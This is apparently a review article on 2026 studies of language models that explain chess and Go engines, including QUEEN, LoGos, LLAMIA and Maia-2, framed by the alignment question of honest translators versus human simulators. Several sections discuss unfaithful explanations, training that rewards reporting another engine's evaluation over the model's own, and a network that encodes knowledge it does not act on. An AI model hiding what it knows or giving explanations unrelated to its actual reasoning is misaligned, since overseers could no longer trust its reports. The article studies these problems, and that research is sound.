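Bhaskar and colleagues graded the explanations on the recommended move, the main line of play meant to justify it, and the prose. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the prose, using Stockfish's analysis for reference. The table gives results for QUEEN and three general models, and its middle columns come from the tactical puzzles.

| Model | Rating | First move not a mistake | Main line free of mistakes | Correct use of chess concepts (1–5) |
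|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.94 |

QUEEN finds much better moves than the general models, but its main lines are only slightly better and its use of concepts is the worst of the four. On 1,000 ordinary positions, its first move was acceptable 97.1% of the time and its whole line 66.6% of the time, so nearly a third of its good first moves came with a line containing a later mistake.

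QUEEN's average score for concepts is between 2 and 3. Under the judge's instructions, a 3 means that an explanation is generally correct but has serious errors about patterns, and a 2 means that such errors make up most of it. In one example analysis, QUEEN describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, though Black's knights start on b8 and g8. GPT-5.6 Sol may be a lenient judge of its own explanations, but Gemini also beat QUEEN on concepts by a clear margin.

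One would expect this result from the training. Stockfish can reject a bad move, but it can't check whether a square is really an outpost or an attack is really a fork. A wrong concept in the analysis of a later position can pass into the merged explanation and then into the next round's training. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

A language model trained to play Go has the same weakness. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LoGos, a model that reads the list of moves played so far, discusses the position in ordinary language and chooses the next move. It isn't connected to an engine. It learned from 10 million positions that KataGo had annotated, about 100,000 human comments, and general reasoning examples from subjects such as mathematics. On a test of 1,000 positions, 88.6% of its moves were among KataGo's candidates, a slightly higher share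 than that of a KataGo version that imitates the strongest amateurs and professionals.

In the last phase of training, LoGos earned a reward for its move and for stating KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning. If it chose KataGo's favorite move and its stated estimate was off by e, the reward was

1 − 0.1 · 10e / (1 + 10e).

An error of 10 percentage points (e = 0.1) would reduce the reward from 1 to 0.95. The maximum reward was 0.8 for KataGo's second and third choices and 0.6 for the next seven. The discussion of the position received no reward, regardless of its quality.

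Ma and colleagues asked strong amateurs to judge 226 of LoGos's answers. They accepted 218 of the moves but only 125 of the explanations, finding 61 ambiguous and 40 wrong. Some explanations misused Go's specialized terms, of which there are more than 600, and others were too vague to be judged wrong, such as remarks about establishing influence in the opening. Of the 218 accepted moves, 97 had an ambiguous or wrong explanation. Judging LoGos by its moves would therefore lead people to greatly overestimate how much they could learn from its explanations.

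### What is lost in text

A simpler way to combine the two kinds of program is to give the engine's output to a language model as text. S I, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, measured how much this loses. Their model, LLAMIA, combines a Leela network with Qwen3, a general language model, in sizes up to 14 billion parameters.

LLAMIA can query Leela at any point in its reasoning, about the current position or a hypothetical one. It receives a short text listing the best moves with their probabilities and evaluations, along with 32 tokens, each a list of numbers in the format Qwen3 uses for words. A small network produces these tokens from 1,024 activations in Leela's second-to-last layer. S I and colleagues first trained only this network, on 5 million positions, until Qwen3 could state Leela's moves from the tokens. They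 then trained the network and Qwen3 together, with rewards for each task.

For comparison, they trained a matching model the same way but gave it only the text. They also trained Qwen3 without any engine. The table shows the results for the largest models.

| Task | Measure | No engine | Text only | Text and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict moves of players rated 1100–1900 | Moves matched | 34% | 45% | 53% |
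| Rank puzzles by difficulty | Correlation | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Rank puzzles by how interesting people find them | Correlation | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explain a move | BLEU-2 | 16.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Comment on a whole game | Judge's score, 0–1 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

(Other tables in the paper give somewhat different scores for LLAMIA on a few tasks, such as 0.67 for difficulty.)

The tokens helped on every task, but least on predicting moves, where a list of Leela's top moves already contains many of the moves people play. The twin could partly judge a puzzle's difficulty from the length of its solution, but nothing in the text indicated how interesting a puzzle was. A larger language model didn't make up for the missing tokens. In judging interest, LLAMIA with 4 billion parameters scored 0.38, far above the 14-billion-parameter twin.

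The extra information came from Leela. When S I and colleagues replaced eight of the 32 tokens with tokens from unrelated positions, the score for interest fell from 0.52 to 0.38. When they replaced all 32 with another network's encoding of the board, it fell to 0.08. LLAMIA did almost as well with the tokens alone as it did with the text included.

S I and colleagues call the difference between LLAMIA and its twin "verbalization debt" and attribute it to the limits of text. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the text was only about 150 tokens long and covered a few moves. A program could also write out the probability of every legal move, or name the features active inside Leela, and a twin that read this longer text might make up much of the difference.

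The activations alone are also less informative than the comparison suggests. A small network trained on them, with no language model, ranked puzzles by difficulty with a correlation of only 0.15 and couldn't predict interest at all. The language model evidently contributes a good deal, perhaps including some knowledge of what people enjoy.

Twelve players, all rated at least 1700, compared commentary from LLAMIA and its twin on 15 positions and preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of their judgments. They also estimated who was winning. In complex positions, the correlation between their estimates and Stockfish's evaluation was 0.69 with LLAMIA's commentary, 0.28 with the twin's and 0.15 with none. This is a good kind of test because it measures what readers learn, but only five of the positions were complex.

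The method also worked with a Go engine. S I and colleagues connected Qwen3 to KataGo and trained it on 8,000 positions to predict amateurs' moves. The combined system matched 48% of the moves of 5-kyu players, who are ordinary club players, and 50% of the moves of 5-dan players, who are much stronger. The text-only twin matched 36% and 39%, and a version of KataGo built to imitate people matched 46% and 50%. So far the Go system only predicts moves, and nobody has trained it to answer questions about a position.

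### Testing a description by playing from it

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave a player a description of an engine's strategy and measured how well the player then did. They define a strategy as a rule that assigns a move to every position. Such a rule is far too long to write down, so for each puzzle they kept only Stockfish's best move, the opponent's three best answers, and Stockfish's reply to each, continuing in this way to the end of the puzzle. A language model then turned this tree of moves into a few paragraphs.

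The player then worked through the puzzle using the description. At each of the opponent's turns, the program tried three moves and continued with the one that the player answered worst. A description that covered only the most likely line would therefore leave the player poorly prepared. Stockfish evaluated the final position, and the researchers converted its evaluation into a chance of winning.

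OpenAI's model o3 averaged 0.622 without help, where perfect play would have given 0.877. It scored 0.851 with the raw tree and 0.813 with its own description of the tree. After o3 criticized and revised the description, it worked as well as the tree. o3's descriptions also raised the score of a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, from 0.195 to 0.580, or to 0.654 after revision. A good description can therefore keep most of the information a player needs, at least for short puzzles. It also grows much more slowly than the tree as the number of variations increases.

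Names of concepts were much less useful. When o3 received only a list of themes, such as "fork", it scored 0.611, no better than without help. When o3 instead wrote descriptions from the themes alone, gpt-oss-120b gained a lot from them. Cui and colleagues read these descriptions and found that o3 had added concrete moves of its own. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have credited the list of themes for advice that came from o3. The same could happen with any language model meant to report an engine's knowledge.

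In a second experiment, 30 students solved puzzles from a children's book on tactics. They averaged 0.437 without help, 0.513 with o3's descriptions and 0.531 with the book's own solutions. When the opponent always played the best reply, they averaged 0.604 with o3's descriptions and 0.573 with the book's solutions. o3's descriptions seem to convey the main line well and the side variations less well, though the differences between the two kinds of description are small compared with the variation in scores.

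This method tests whether a description leads players to Stockfish's moves. A player could therefore succeed even if the description gave wrong reasons for the right moves.

### Translator or simulator

None of these systems can show whether its training produces a direct translator or a human simulator.

QUEEN's four stages of questions contain no human errors to imitate and involve no knowledge gap. Later training adds explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol, which may include common human beliefs about chess, but nobody has recorded which of these beliefs are false or which ones Leela's network contradicts.

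QUEEN's numerical evaluations don't report Leela's either. Stockfish's evaluation overwrites the number in every training example, so QUEEN learns to predict Stockfish's evaluation. When Leela's network gives a different evaluation, the training penalizes QUEEN for reporting it. This makes QUEEN more useful to chess players, but it rewards accuracy over honesty in Friedl and colleagues' sense.

Still, QUEEN's design would suit a chess version of the experiment that Christiano outlined for Go. After the four stages, researchers could train the model on weak players' opinions about who is winning. They could use endings with up to seven pieces, where tablebases give the true result, and compare the model's answers with Leela's own win, draw and loss probabilities. SmolLM3 would complicate this a little because it learned from human writing, so a typical human mistake could come from that earlier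 training instead of the weak players' answers. A second copy of the model, connected to a scrambled version of Leela, would show how often that happens.

LLAMIA is by design closer to a human simulator. When the task is to predict the moves of a player rated 1100, a beginner's mistake is often the right answer. In 48% of episodes on this kind of task, LLAMIA queried Leela for a recommendation and then chose a different move. It gave the move a person would play even though a better one was available. That answer is honest when the question is what a person would do, but a human simulator would also give it when the question is which move is best.

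S I and colleagues also tested how humanlike LLAMIA's play looks. The same twelve players identified it as the machine in 39% of trials, compared with 72% for the twin. The researchers say LLAMIA had no supervision from human moves. But its reward for predicting moves depended on how highly it ranked the move the person actually played, so its resemblance to people is not very surprising.

The commentary task also uses a human standard. LLAMIA learned it from 1,900 games narrated by Agadmator, a popular chess commentator on YouTube. GPT-4o scored the commentary for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, but not accuracy, using Leela's best lines and the original narration as references. If the narrator misjudges a position, LLAMIA might score well for agreeing with either reference. Researchers could find positions in the 100 test games where the narrator and Leela clearly disagree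 and check which one LLAMIA follows. This would take little new work and would address the question more directly than any result published so far.

### Inside a network that imitates weaker players

A model that simulates weaker people may still contain better knowledge than it shows. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) looked for such knowledge in Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the move a person would make. Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as an input, in 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and uses the same weights for all of them. Researchers can therefore give it the same position twice and change only the strength of the player it imitates.

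Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ratings. The network might blunder because it fails to detect important facts about the position, such as a threat to a bishop, or it might detect them and choose a poor move anyway.

Researchers trained linear probes on Maia-2's activations for 172 concepts that a program can check on the board, including threats, control of squares and king safety. The probes were right about 96% of the time. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the player ratings Maia-2 imitates, and a probe trained at one rating also worked at the others. When Maia-2 imitates a beginner who overlooks a threat, its activations still encode the threat.

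The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into a choice of move, separately for 71 of the concepts. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A last layer trained only on activations from the highest rating reached 80.0% at the lowest. In another test, they used a sparse autoencoder to strengthen the features linked to the relevant concept, without retraining Maia-2. This raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%.

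These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to find a simulator's hidden knowledge by examining its activations, because Maia-2's weak play comes mostly from how it uses what it has computed. But the 172 concepts describe only the current position. A plan that takes five moves might well disappear from the activations at low ratings, and Jiao and colleagues identify this as a question for later work.

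The recovery also depended on knowing the right answers. Jiao and colleagues retrained the last layer on the best moves, as confirmed by an engine, but labelers who already knew those moves wouldn't need to elicit anything from the network. A more practical method would train on questions people can check and rely on the improvement carrying over to questions they can't. It didn't carry over here, since a layer retrained for one concept did worse than the original network on positions about other concepts, except at the lowest ratings. Only one layer was changed, so a less restricted method might do better.

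Maia-2 also differs from the case that worries alignment researchers because it may contain no knowledge that people lack. It learned from human games, and even its highest setting imitates strong amateurs and masters. A user can also get stronger play from it by raising its rating input, whereas a reporter that had learned to simulate its labelers would have no such control. Jiao and colleagues caution that language models may not imitate weaker people in the same way.

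### Whether an explanation matches the engine's computation

A language model can recommend the engine's move and describe the position correctly, yet give an explanation that has nothing to do with how the engine chose the move. None of the studies of QUEEN, LLAMIA, LoGos and verbal strategies appears to have tested for this directly.

Bhaskar and colleagues came closest when they compared QUEEN's moves with Leela's. They chose 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, so that the choice of move would reveal a preference. QUEEN picked Leela's move in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. They regard the disagreement as a good sign, because it suggests that QUEEN doesn't copy Leela's move and generate a reason for it afterwards. It also means that in more than half of these positions, QUEEN's explanation supports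 a move that Leela's network would not have chosen. Its explanations are about its own decisions, which it bases partly on Leela's activations.

S I and colleagues showed, by replacing some of LLAMIA's tokens, that Leela's activations affect the commentary, but not that the reasons given in the commentary are Leela's. Press and Golubev had language models propose short programs to explain an engine's moves, and they state that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

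Language models may not even explain their own moves faithfully. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested this on 200 endgame puzzles by checking how easily a model's move could be recovered from its explanation. It was easy when the explanation mentioned the move, but with all such hints removed, the explanation helped only a little more than the position alone. The text did have some influence, since a plausible explanation taken from a different puzzle made the correct move less likely, but the reasons contained very little of the information about the decision.

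Researchers could test QUEEN more directly by changing Leela's activations, as Jenner and colleagues did to study its look-ahead. They would take a puzzle in which Leela's first move depends on a particular second move, and disrupt the activations on that second move's square. If QUEEN's explanation drew on Leela's look-ahead, the second move should disappear from the explanation or become less prominent. If the explanation stayed the same, QUEEN had probably computed the continuation itself.

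Puzzles in which Leela's middle layers find a winning move that its last layers reject would be even more informative. QUEEN receives activations from all of Leela's layers, so it could in principle report the winning move that Leela doesn't play. Sandmann and colleagues identified thousands of these puzzles, but in an earlier Leela network, so researchers would first have to find similar ones for the network that QUEEN uses. They could then ask QUEEN which move wins and which move Leela would play. If QUEEN answered both questions correctly, people would learn something they couldn't learn by watching Leela's moves.
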